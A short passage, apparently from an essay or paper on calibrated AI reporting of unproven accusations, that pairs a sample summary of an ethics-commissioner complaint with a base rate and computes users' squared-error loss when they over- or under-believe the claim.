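> The ethics commissioner is investigating a complaint that the member didn't declare a paid job. A former assistant made the complaint in May and attached two invoices. The member says the work was unpaid and the invoices covered travel. The commissioner hasn't decided yet. Since 2015, the commissioner has upheld 21 of the 60 complaints that went to a full investigation, but the evidence in this case may be stronger or weaker than usual.

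An attributed summary works well with a base rate here. The complaint has a named author and documents, and reporting official proceedings usually carries less legal risk than repeating rumours. The reference class is unusually clear, because the commissioner publishes every decision and the complaint has already reached a full investigation.

If the evidence supports a probability of about 35%, a user who treats the investigation as proof and believes the claim at 80% has an excess loss of 0.20, while one who accepts the denial and ends at 5% has a loss of 0.09. Both are larger than any loss in the table for the minister and the piano teacher, so careful wording can improve a user's understanding most when an accusation has some evidence behind it. Once the commissioner publishes a decision, the system should lead with it and drop the base rate.
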